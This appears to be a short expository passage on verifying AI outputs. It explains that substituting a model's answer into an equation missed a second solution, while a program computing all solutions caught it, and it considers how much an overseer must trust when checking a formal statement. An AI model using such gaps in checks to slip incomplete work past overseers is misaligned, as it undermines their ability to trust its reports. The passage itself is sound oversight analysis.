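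A different check improved one part of the system. For a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2, the model proposed only 2. Substituting 2 into the equation confirmed that it was a solution but could not show that 0 was missing. The omission became obvious when the algebra program instead calculated all the solutions from the equation and compared them with the model's answer. The overseer then had to trust only the program and the equation. Anyone can compare the equation with the original problem, which takes much less work than finding every solution by hand.

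The four questions don't always have the same answer. Having to check only the formal statement of the Yang–Mills result, rather than its proof, is a great improvement for an overseer who can consult the few people able to judge that statement. Without their help, the overseer has less to take on trust but is no better at noticing when the statement is wrong.
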